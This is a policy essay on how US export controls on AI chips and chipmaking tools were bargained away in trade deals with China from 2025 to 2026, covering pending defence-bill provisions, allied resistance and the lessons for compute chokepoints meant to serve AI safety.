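Because the law leaves so much to officials' discretion, access to them matters. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months before Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025. Nvidia was also among the strongest opponents of curbs on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. It did not get everything it wanted, since BIS issued the remote-access rule and the government still refuses to license Blackwell chips for China. But an exporter knows what a licence is worth, while nobody outside the government can easily measure the harm a refusal prevents.

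Government departments also have different missions. Commerce, unlike Defense, promotes trade. ECRA tells the president to rely on several departments "as appropriate". The procedure for settling their disagreements over licences comes from a 1995 executive order, which a president can rewrite, and Congress said only that export controls "should be consistent" with that procedure (U.S. Code). BIS has already excluded Defense and Energy from deciding which companies join the Emirates' exempt list.

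The dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of helping Chinese buyers get Nvidia chips, shows how one department can prevail. Commerce leads the committee that makes Entity List decisions, which also includes State, Defense and Energy. But Curi and Caputo report that when officials repeatedly raised Megaspeed in meetings of deputies, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that it was "a decision for the secretary". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that his deputy had been "pushing this for months", according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports*. By then Commerce had added no company to the list for more than a year, after adding 264 Chinese companies in 2024.

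Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November, ten days after Bessent's interview. BIS had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, so political pressure explains the date better than a sudden increase in evidence. The reason for the earlier delay is less certain. The New York Times reported that BIS stopped its investigation after Nvidia intervened, but a person familiar with the case denied this, and Commerce said it had followed proper procedure when the case went to the Justice Department.

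Different missions only partly explain the quarrel. Bessent had negotiated the truces with China and had called the H20 a negotiating chip, so the Treasury had not consistently defended strict controls. He and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also been rivals since they both sought the job of Treasury secretary. If departmental interests and personal rivalries can decide whether a suspected smuggler keeps its suppliers, the control's stated purpose has little influence on the outcome.

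ECRA gives the president the power to control exports, and the departments act for him. Trump was therefore using his own authority when he announced the terms for the H20 and the H200. In November 2026 he and Vice President JD Vance also pressed Nvidia's directors to bring Huang back. Asked about the Megaspeed dispute, Trump said that one of his secretaries "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blow-up with China", and that he understood both sides (Hindustan Times). In these remarks he treated the Entity List decision as a question about relations with Beijing, although it was supposed to depend on whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips.

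### The defence bill

Three bills in Congress would narrow the president's discretion to different degrees. The AI Overwatch Act covers sales of AI chips, the Match Act covers the machines that make them, and the Chip Security Act would require location verification. All three depend on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

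In July 2026, senators planned to add all three to their version of the defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. By mid-October the full House had passed its own version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The scandal over Huang and Megaspeed then prompted the leaders of both parties in the House to support chip restrictions. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to join the final package, Eastland reports. Both houses still had to vote on that package.

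Trump had not endorsed the bills by early November, although the White House had contributed remote-access provisions to the AI Overwatch Act. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects him to sign, because the defence bill contains the military spending he wants and funds the war with Iran (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*). Congress may therefore be able to limit the president's bargaining by passing the limits together with spending he wants.

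### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a part in decisions on exporting AI chips to China and other "countries of concern". How much this would constrain a president depends on what happens when Congress objects. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto, as when it tries to stop a foreign arms sale. If chip licences follow that model, opponents would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027, so they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

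Congressional review would be useful even if Congress usually failed to block sales, because officials would have to explain a sale before the chips shipped. Under the current rules, lawmakers may not learn about a licence until long after Commerce has issued it.

The ban in the bill is stronger. It would stop companies from selling chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. An earlier version set two years, and Lau and colleagues describe a revised text that would make the ban permanent. The length matters because Trump has talked of allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, which means late 2028 at the earliest. An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would end in June 2028, before the sales he has discussed, but it would still prevent him from offering the chips in a trade deal while it lasted.

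There is good reason to set a time limit. The 1998 satellite law had no end date and stayed in force long after officials thought it harmful, while BIS suspended the affiliates rule within six weeks. An 18-month ban falls between the two, because the president can't trade it away and Congress has to reassess the danger before renewing it.

The ban passes the exchange test, but it would not cover the H200. The government could go on approving H200 sales case by case and collecting 25 percent of their value, which is the clearest example of mission creep in the chip controls. The bill's provisions on remote access may do more to keep the controls tied to security. They would write limits like those in the November 2026 rule into statute, so BIS could not suspend them after a summit.

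### The Match Act

The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments for a set period. After that, the administration would have to apply American controls to those companies directly. This is a serious threat to ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China.

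The Match Act would turn the pressure that BIS once put on the Dutch government over ASML's machines into a standing procedure. This is leverage over allies, but it would mostly serve the security purpose, because the concession Washington wants is a matching export control. A Dutch restriction on Dutch machines reduces the same risk that American restrictions are meant to reduce. If a Chinese chip factory cannot buy an American machine but can buy a Japanese one, the American control achieves little.

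American toolmakers would also benefit, because their foreign competitors would lose sales that the American firms have already lost. Just Security reports that allies already suspected the Biden administration of pursuing commercial competition in the name of security. The Match Act's sponsors have not always helped to dispel that suspicion. When Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, called for the act to pass, he cited Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, but that case is about finished chips, and a control on chipmaking machines would not have affected it.

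A late change to the bill also makes it easier to misuse. The original text would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The revised version lets them do the work with American permission. There may be sound reasons to allow some repairs, such as those at a plant that makes simple chips for cars. But officials could also trade that permission for unrelated concessions, which they could not have done under a flat ban. For example, an American negotiator could offer the Dutch government permission for ASML's repairs in return for lower European tariffs or an investment in Ohio.

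## What bargaining did to the controls' security value

The Dutch government began looking for a way around the Match Act before Congress had voted on it. In September 2026 Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he was confident of reaching a compromise with President Trump over ASML's sales to China, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). CSIS argues that allies and adversaries have good reason to doubt American controls now that Washington has traded some of them away, and that the United States has lost "its ability to use the tool as intended". It also links the new use of controls, more loosely, to Chinese substitutes for American technology, slow licensing and China's own export restrictions. American officials had restricted chip sales for two and a half years before they began trading the restrictions in the spring of 2025, so bargaining cannot explain anything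 that was already happening in 2024.

### Allied governments

If an ally restricts its own companies and Washington later drops its matching control in a trade deal, the ally's companies will have lost Chinese customers while their American competitors get theirs back.

Dutch objections grew sharper during 2026. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, and said that keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands had to happen "on a voluntary basis" (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). By mid-November his government had formally rejected the bill. A week later he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

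These statements are mostly about American law applying in Dutch territory, and about money. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that ASML earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, and that its finance chief expected a full ban on servicing machines there to cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. On the 2025 figures, that is more than €4.5 billion a year. A government facing a loss of that size would resist even a control that Washington had never used in bargaining.

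The allies' reluctance also began before the bargaining. The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former American officials in 2025, reports that Dutch and Japanese officials hesitated throughout 2022. They agreed to join the controls in January 2023, after the United States had acted alone, but kept narrower rules on which companies and tools to restrict and on whether their nationals could service machines in China. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, described his government's reasoning as "we can accept this loss but we cannot accept conflict with the United States".

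Bargaining did give the reluctant governments a better argument. According to IO+, critics of the Match Act point out that Nvidia is allowed to sell advanced chips to China while Washington wants ASML to stop selling older machines there. Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis and German MEP Bernd Lange are among the officials who say this selective enforcement could erode European trust. Matt Axelrod, who ran enforcement at BIS under President Biden, told The Wire China that China had long accused the United States of using export controls for economic leverage, and that American officials had consistently denied it. That denial is much harder to make now that two cabinet secretaries have described the H20 as part of a trade deal.

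The allies have changed what they say more than what they do. The Dutch controls on ASML's machines were still in force in June 2026, and the company has never shipped its most advanced ones to China. The damage may come when Washington makes its next request. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take a long time to hurt them. But without maintenance, their factories would start to produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. A Dutch government that expects Washington to trade away a servicing restriction later has a reason to resist imposing one. Jetten's confidence fits that expectation, but most prime ministers would try to negotiate over a foreign bill that threatened their country's most valuable company.

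National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* advises exporters that the effective date of the suspended affiliates rule may depend "as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy".

### Chinese substitutes for Nvidia

The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) gives the research company IDC's figures for the AI accelerators, or AI chips, that suppliers shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Most of the 2025 figures below are calculated from the growth rates.

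| Chips shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1.2 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | more than 300,000 | 572,000 |
| All suppliers | about 1.9 million | 2.0 million |
| Nvidia's share | about 64% | 34% |

IDC did not say which Nvidia models it had counted, or whether its count included smuggled chips. As of 11 May 2026, none of the chips that Commerce had approved for China had shipped. Many of the 678,000 were therefore probably weaker models or chips that arrived without a licence.

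Forecasters expect the trend to continue. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that the two companies are set to dominate, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* has the highest forecast in its title. A high market share does not mean that China has enough chips. If imports stopped, Chinese suppliers would have 100 percent of the market without making any more chips. Huawei's growth of up to 90 percent in a year is better evidence that Chinese chips are replacing imports, although a count of chips ignores how powerful each one is.

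The original controls would have caused much of this. In *Chips, China and Choke Points*, a law journal article written in May 2025, before the truces, Steinfeld argued that export controls were giving the Chinese government and Chinese companies a stronger motive to develop their own technology. CSIS agrees, and adds that the controls led Chinese organisations that had been less committed to self-reliance to pursue it too. For the first two years the motive did Nvidia little visible harm. The Wire China reports that Nvidia's Chinese revenue almost tripled from 2022 to 2024, helped by chips it had redesigned to stay under the limits.

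Nvidia's shipments fell only after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. Bargaining probably contributed to Chinese regulators' later decision to discourage purchases, because it is hard to plan a data centre around a chip whose legal status changes twice within four months. Chinese customers would have had less reason to switch to Huawei if sales had continued steadily. But the steady ban that critics of the bargaining prefer would have left them no choice, so the bargaining may have caused no more substitution than that ban would have.

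Chip-design software is a clearer case. CSIS reports that when the United States restricted it for a few weeks in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese software companies, and that the urgency continued after the restriction ended. Bargaining caused this response, because the United States had imposed the restriction to gain leverage. CSIS does not say how much money moved. Chinese chip designers may need as many years to replace American software as satellite makers needed to design out American parts.

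### Slower licences

CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes the March 2026 survey in which 56 percent of companies reported average review times above 180 days. Three trade associations distributed the survey between January and March. Of the 41 companies that responded, 31 gave substantive answers, and about two-thirds of those were in the semiconductor industry. Only 27 seem to have given a review time, so the 56 percent would be 15 companies. Six reported averages within the 90-day limit.

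More than half of the respondents to the CSIS survey said they had lost business because of delays. CSIS gives the share with more than $10 million of delayed exports as 76 percent in its survey report and 42 percent in its essay on mission creep. The first figure is consistent with 13 of the 17 companies that disclosed an amount, and the second with 13 of all 31 respondents. The sample is small, companies with complaints were more likely to answer, and CSIS could not verify the answers.

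Official figures show a smaller slowdown. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng 2026), a survey report from the US-China Business Council, quotes BIS's average review times of 38 days in 2023 and 62 days in 2025. If these averages count only completed reviews, they leave out applications that are still waiting. They also cover many goods that are simpler to assess than chips. In the council's own July 2026 survey, which had 31 respondents, 31 percent of companies reported applications pending for one to two years.

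The trade talks can explain only part of the delay. Companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the last stage while officials waited for guidance from BIS's leaders, as one would expect if the truces had held them up. Exporters whose primary market was China reported a median wait of 210 days. But the seven companies that sold mainly elsewhere reported 135 days, which a truce with China does not explain.

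Staffing explains more of the slowdown. By September 2025, according to The Wire China, BIS had lost at least 30 percent of the employees who worked on export policy and licences, through cuts and resignations. CSIS concludes that the problems are mainly administrative. White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the slower pace, saying that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" such decisions were over (Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*).

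A slow licence also keeps goods out of China while the review lasts. The delay weakens security mainly when the buyer can buy from someone else. In the council's survey, 82 percent of companies said their pending licences covered items with comparable foreign alternatives, and 73 percent said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors. Those percentages are consistent with only 11 companies having answered, or possibly 22.

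### Fewer companies on the Entity List

The strongest evidence that bargaining weakened the controls comes from the Entity List. The figures up to 2024 come from CSIS and count only Chinese companies. The figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 come from the law firm Miller & Chevalier and count additions from every country.

| Period | Additions |
|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | 10 Chinese companies a year |
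| 2019–2022 | 50 Chinese companies a year |
| 2023 | 154 Chinese companies |
| 2024 | 264 Chinese companies |
| January to October 2025 | 143 from all countries |
| November 2025 to June 2026 | none |
| July to November 2026 | 7, all on 23 November |

Koren's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* links the fall in additions to the Busan truce, and the dates support this. BIS added 61 companies and other organisations in September and October 2025. According to the research company Kharon, 23 of those added in September were Chinese companies. After the Busan meeting on 30 October, BIS added none for more than a year. Staff losses cannot explain the sudden stop, because BIS had already lost many of its specialists when it made the autumn additions.

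Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that several Chinese companies had been due for listing because they supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. Pausing listings does not reduce the danger from those drones. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told the paper that the lack of listings showed that "trade policy is overshadowing" the list's security purpose.

Suspending the affiliates rule left a larger gap. Koren writes that the rule would have covered an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. At its 2024 rate, BIS would need about 76 years to list that many by name.

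The pause left earlier restrictions in place, including the ban on Nvidia's best chips and the list, which had more than 3,400 entries in September 2025. Officials could still tighten controls during a truce, as they did with the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### Retaliation, and its use against Japan

China had the legal means to retaliate before the bargaining began. CSIS describes China's 2020 export control law as closely modelled on the American system, and in 2023 China began requiring licences for exports of gallium, germanium and graphite. In December 2024 it banned dual-use exports to American military users and claimed authority over re-exports from other countries.

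In 2026 China used similar rules against Japan, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi angered Beijing in November 2025 with remarks about Taiwan. On 6 January it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and for any use that would add to Japan's military capabilities. The ban applied to re-exporters anywhere in the world, according to *China Bans Exports of Dual-Use Items to Japanese Military* (2026), by the German law firm GvW. On 24 February the commerce ministry barred 20 organisations, including parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, from receiving dual-use goods. It put 20 more, including Subaru, on a watch list (Reuters, *China imposes export curbs on 20 Japanese firms over remilitarisation* (2026)). In June it added another 20 to each list (Xinhua, *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026)).

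The 78 percent fall in rare-earth shipments that CSIS calculated covers the first two months, and for most of that time Beijing had not said which companies its controls targeted. Many Chinese exporters therefore stopped selling rare earths to Japan altogether, according to Jiji Press' *China's Tighter Export Controls May Be Aimed at Stabilizing Trade*. The article suggests that Beijing may have published the February list partly to let ordinary trade resume. Japan has also begun to look for other sources. *Tokyo urges China to revoke export control ban hitting 20 Japanese entities* (Kurt, 2026) reports that Takaichi told ministers to speed up test mining of rare earths on the Pacific seabed, though the site is 1,900 kilometres from Tokyo and costs remain a problem.

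CSIS writes that America's undisciplined use of controls "essentially gives China license to do the same". This is a weak explanation of the Japanese case, because that dispute was over Taiwan, not American chips. Japanese buyers had already reported a halt in Chinese rare-earth shipments during a territorial dispute in 2010. The American example probably influenced the form of China's rules more than the decision to use them.

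Bargaining may have made retaliation against the United States more attractive. Twice in 2025 China restricted rare earths and the United States then withdrew or suspended controls, so Chinese officials could reasonably expect such restrictions to work again. China kept its minerals ban suspended after the remote-access rule, which is evidence that retaliation is not automatic, but it may be waiting to see what happens when the truce ends.

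### The gap in computing power

None of this has brought China close to the computing power available elsewhere. Chatham House, which doubts that chip controls can contain Chinese AI, accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Sales figures allow a rough comparison:

- IDC's count comes to about a million chips a quarter in China. Treating each as equal to an H100 is generous, since an H20 has 15 percent of an H100's processing performance.
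- Nvidia's revenue in the October 2026 quarter was $115.8 billion, almost all of it from outside China. If $100 billion of that paid for Blackwell chips at $50,000 each, including a share of the servers and networking, Nvidia sold 2 million of them. At a TPP of 40,000 each, they equal about 5 million H100s.

On these assumptions, the rest of the world was adding about five times as much computing power as China. If the chips cost twice as much, the ratio would be two and a half. The estimate compares different quarters and leaves out the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. It also counts chips in Malaysia that Chinese companies rent and does not separate the United States from other buyers.

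The gap survived partly because China refused chips. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips by May 2026. If all of them had been H200s and had arrived, they would have nearly matched a quarter's supply in IDC's count. Approvals are a better measure than deliveries of how much security American officials were willing to give up.

### Do flexible controls last longer?

Compromise can also make a control easier to sustain politically, because companies and allies that keep some business have less reason to fight it. The 1981 pipeline sanctions made no such allowance for European companies and lasted 11 months. A Trump administration official made a related argument about the H20, telling The Wire China that "we still controlled a chip that was previously uncontrolled". Biden officials replied that they would have restricted it in time.

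The equipment makers' experience gives the argument some support. One person familiar with their lobbying told the magazine that they cooperated enough to persuade officials to write targeted rules, and kept doing a great deal of business in China. The same person thought this may have been a mistake. Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn", according to a former Commerce official, and in 2023 BIS banned the chips Nvidia had redesigned for China.

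BIS can adjust export controls without seeking concessions from other governments. For example, it can raise a threshold when older chips lose their military importance and publish its reasons. The bargaining has also reduced the administration's support in Congress, where members of both parties now want to write the ban on Blackwell chips into law.

Enough flexibility can also make a control ineffective. In August 2025 Trump suggested that he might let China buy a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. Even with a 50 percent cut, the chip's TPP would be about 20,000, more than an H100's and four times the threshold that BIS set in 2023. Saif Khan, who helped design the Biden controls, said that selling unlimited numbers of such chips would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

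## What this implies for chokepoints justified by AI safety

Some of the people who most want a chokepoint on advanced chips do not much mind which country leads in AI. They fear that someone will lose control of an AI system or use one to build a weapon, and they want governments to be able to stop a dangerous training run wherever it happens. The US chip controls are the closest thing to such a power that any government has built, and officials have spent almost two years trading parts of them away. One can use that record to argue against the whole idea:

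1. Anyone who can cut off dangerous developers from chips can cut off other buyers too, and can therefore demand concessions for supplying them.
2. Whoever holds this power will repeatedly be tempted to use it that way.
3. Laws that confine the power to its original purpose are too weak to prevent this.
4. Such bargaining makes the control worse at preventing catastrophes, or does harm of its own.

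If all four premises of the argument from drift hold, nobody should build a chokepoint for the sake of AI safety, or at least no single state should hold one.

Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through computing power, warned that any body with so much control could abuse it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, goes further. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up protective technologies without giving central authorities more power. He objects to centralised safety measures because "the center is often itself the source of risk", and he faults export controls for trusting one's own side and distrusting the other. He published this in January 2025, before the bargaining with China began, so he was objecting to the controls as the Biden administration had designed them, and what officials have done since then strengthens his objection.

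### Chips that all run or all stop

Buterin nevertheless described a chokepoint that he could accept. He would rely first on liability law, making AI's users, and the companies that build or offer it, pay for damage. If he were convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. One way to do this would work as follows:

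1. Manufacturers put a trusted component in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Once a week the component needs signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
3. If all three bodies sign, the hardware keeps running. If any of them refuses, it stops.
4. The signatures do not name particular devices, so the ones that keep one machine running keep every machine running.

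Even a strong chokepoint is hard to use for extracting concessions if access can't be granted selectively. A chip licence is valuable to its holder partly because others cannot get one, and Commerce could approve H200s for ten Chinese companies and refuse the rest. Under Buterin's scheme, the same signatures would keep machines running in both Shanghai and Virginia, so nobody could offer a Shanghai data centre another week of operation in return for rare-earth magnets. A government could still threaten to block the signatures to put pressure on Beijing. But if the rest of the world adds about five times as much computing power as China, as sales in late 2026 suggest, carrying out that threat would idle about five times as much new capacity elsewhere as in China.

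The scheme still leaves room for a hold-up. A government with few data centres would lose little from a worldwide shutdown, and if it controlled one of the three bodies it could demand a price for that body's signature. Requiring only two signatures would make this harder, but it would also make a justified shutdown less likely. Suppose that each body has a 2 percent chance in any year of refusing for a bad reason, and an 80 percent chance of refusing in a real emergency, independently of the others:

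| Signatures needed to keep running | Chance of an unjustified stop in a year | Chance of a stop in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.9% | 99.2% |
| Any two | 0.1% | 89.6% |

The inputs are invented, and real bodies would not act independently, because the same governments belong to most of them. But any rule that makes an emergency stop easier also makes extortion easier.

A more serious limitation is that the signatures govern only whether chips run. The United States could still decide who may buy them and keep every licence, cap and investment condition it has now. Buterin thinks that militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and that building the rule into hardware would make them hard to exempt. Random inspections could help enforce the rule, but a government with chipmakers on its territory could order a batch without the component and keep inspectors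 away.

The scheme is also too blunt for most safety enforcement. If one company skipped its safety tests, the three bodies could stop it only by stopping everyone, and they would probably do nothing. To stop only that company, a regulator must be able to treat buyers differently, which also lets an official sell exceptions. Buterin's proposal therefore shows that the power to impose a worldwide pause need not give those who hold it much to bargain with, but it does not show the same for a system that enforces rules on individual developers.

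### Nuclear inspectors and nuclear suppliers

Nuclear safeguards are the best-known attempt to govern a dangerous technology through its physical inputs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. Governments declare how much uranium and plutonium they have and where it is. Inspectors measure the material, check seals and cameras, and look for significant discrepancies, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors can find a country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council.

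The inspections have stayed close to this purpose for decades. They became more intrusive after 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, but the agency published the new terms in 1997 and each government decided whether to accept them. A power can expand in this way without mission creep. The agency's statute also forbids it to attach political, economic or military conditions to its assistance that conflict with the statute.

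That prohibition probably matters less than how the system works. The agency does not own the reactors or most of the fuel, so its officials have little to sell, and no single government can direct them. This is evidence against the premises about temptation and weak laws, at least for a body whose main job is taking inventory.

Politics still influenced the IAEA Board's judgements. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated some plutonium, and the Board expressed concern but made no formal finding against it. The Board found Iran in breach the next year and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. Iran had hidden far more for far longer, which justifies much of the difference, but South Korea was also an American ally. Before the 2006 vote, the American ambassador in New Delhi publicly warned that India's own nuclear deal with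 Washington could fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India then voted against Iran. The US government was using an unrelated benefit to influence a judgement about safeguards, rather than trading away a safeguard for an unrelated benefit, but this too damaged confidence in the outcome.

Inspectors' access can also serve other ends. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission searching Iraq for chemical and biological weapons, a separate body from the IAEA, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. In June 2025 the IAEA Board again found Iran in breach, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iran accused the agency of providing a pretext for the attack and suspended cooperation.

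The governments that sell nuclear technology did worse at keeping to their purpose. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and later agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities. In 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner and hoped to sell it reactors. India offered some concessions, such as inspections at more civilian reactors, but kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group decides by consensus, so several governments with doubts had to give way for the exemption to pass. Shared control made the exemption slower and more public than an American licence would have been, but did not prevent it.

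In Farrell and Newman's terms, the inspectors watch a network and the suppliers can cut others off from it. Only the suppliers traded access for something else. AI controls could divide the roles the same way, with an international body recording where chips are while governments keep control of sales. Under the Chip Security Act, by contrast, Commerce could hold both the record of chips and the power to license them.

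AI inspectors would also see less than nuclear inspectors do. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and that later arms talks capped missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks like one where a model is answering users' questions. An AI inspectorate could confirm that 10,000 chips were in Johor, but it would need much more intrusive access to learn whether they were being used for anything dangerous.

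### What the law can hold

The history of chip controls supports the premise that legal limits are weak only for laws like the Export Control Reform Act, which lists many purposes and lets the president choose among them. Even its clearest limit, the ban on licence fees, did not stop the government from collecting 25 percent through customs. Congress can give a president less discretion, as it did in the 1998 satellite law and could do with the proposed temporary ban on Blackwell chips. But an outright ban works better for restricting specific products than for judging whether a particular training run is safe.

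### Leverage that buys safety

Bargaining need not damage safety if the holder of the chokepoint asks for safety measures in return. In the Gulf, G42 gave up its Huawei equipment to get American technology, which made the chips there harder to misuse. A much larger bargain would exchange access to technology for limits on AI development.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. If the control's purpose is safety, using it as leverage for such an agreement passes the exchange test, because a Chinese limit on dangerous training runs reduces the danger that the control addresses.

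The bargaining since 2025 has made such a deal harder to get. A threat works only if the other side believes the control will stay until it agrees and end once it complies. After the truces of 2025, Chinese officials know they can get relief by restricting rare earths, without slowing their AI companies. And if Washington has already lifted a restriction in exchange for magnets, it cannot offer to lift it again for a safety agreement.

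If the United States sold China more chips in return for a promise to slow AI development, China would also be better able to break that promise. The deal would be safer if the United States offered something else, such as lower tariffs, or if both sides first had a way to check each other's data centres.

Little of the leverage used so far has gone toward AI safety. The published export-control terms of the truces with China covered chips, software, ethane, minerals and company lists. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Washington announced an extension of the truce, but nothing they published shows that one was exchanged for the other.

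### How far the chip record carries over

The US government built the chip controls to hold back a rival, so they are imperfect evidence about a control designed to make AI safe. One difference is who would want to bargain. The existing controls fall mainly on one country, which wants them gone and can retaliate with chokepoints of its own. A rule that applied to every large training run would not single out a foreign government, but it would give American AI companies a reason to seek exemptions, and they are closer to the officials who would grant them. Nvidia got the GAIN AI Act removed from a defence bill even though the Act only concerned who could buy chips first.

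Every clear case of asking for money in return for access to chips comes from one administration, which is another reason for caution. Earlier presidents bargained with export controls too, but mostly with less dangerous goods and for political or security concessions. A defender of chokepoints can reasonably say that the last two years show how one president governs. This is only partly reassuring, because a safety control would have to last through several presidents. If each president had a one-in-five chance of trading it away, the control would have only about a one-in-three chance of surviving five presidents.

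Officials might also be less willing to trade away a control they thought protected humanity from extinction, but there is some reason to doubt this. BIS said in 2022 that advanced chips could help China design nuclear weapons, and a later administration still sold access to them. Harm from an uncontrolled AI would be even harder to show to voters than harm from a missile, and officials who doubted the danger could easily justify accepting payment.

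A control meant to keep the United States ahead can succeed even if a rival gets many chips, but one meant to prevent a catastrophe may have to keep chips from every reckless developer. The Commerce Department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, for example. If they were all H200s running together at a third of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, in a little over three weeks. The approval leaves the American lead mostly intact, but it could let another company train a model large enough to need safety tests. Bargaining would therefore damage a safety control more than it has damaged the existing ones.

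### Security controls in the plans to slow AI

In 2026 some advocates of slower AI development began to rely on the export controls that officials had built to keep ahead of China. But *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that brought the idea of a slowdown into the mainstream, did not mention chips. Its signatories were 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They wrote that companies were close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

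The statement does not specify what these tools would be, and its signatories do not agree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, signed without knowing what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. His worry resembles the argument from drift, although he does not tie it to chips.

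Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much more specific. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each leading AI company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought that one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Buterin's emergency stop would last about as long.

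Chips matter to the plan because of China. As *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the essay, Chinese projects could overtake democracies that slow down by more than their lead. Amodei therefore wants to keep that lead "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, and to stop selling AI chips to China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supports restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

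Sullivan used almost the same words in 2022 to explain why the United States had abandoned its sliding scale. He wanted the lead as a source of military and economic advantage, whereas Amodei wants to use some of it for safety work. Under Amodei's plan, every chip that Washington trades for a concession reduces the time available for that work. A twelve-month lead would let American companies take up to twelve months longer over safety, but if officials let China buy enough chips to cut the lead to six months, the companies would lose half of that time.

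Amodei's company, Anthropic, had already been making the rivalry argument. In its testimony for a Senate hearing in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In June 2026 Amodei listed chip controls among the policies that safety advocates had supported to preserve options for later. This added a safety purpose to the security one. The addition makes the purpose of the controls harder to identify, but it is not mission creep, because he has argued for it publicly.

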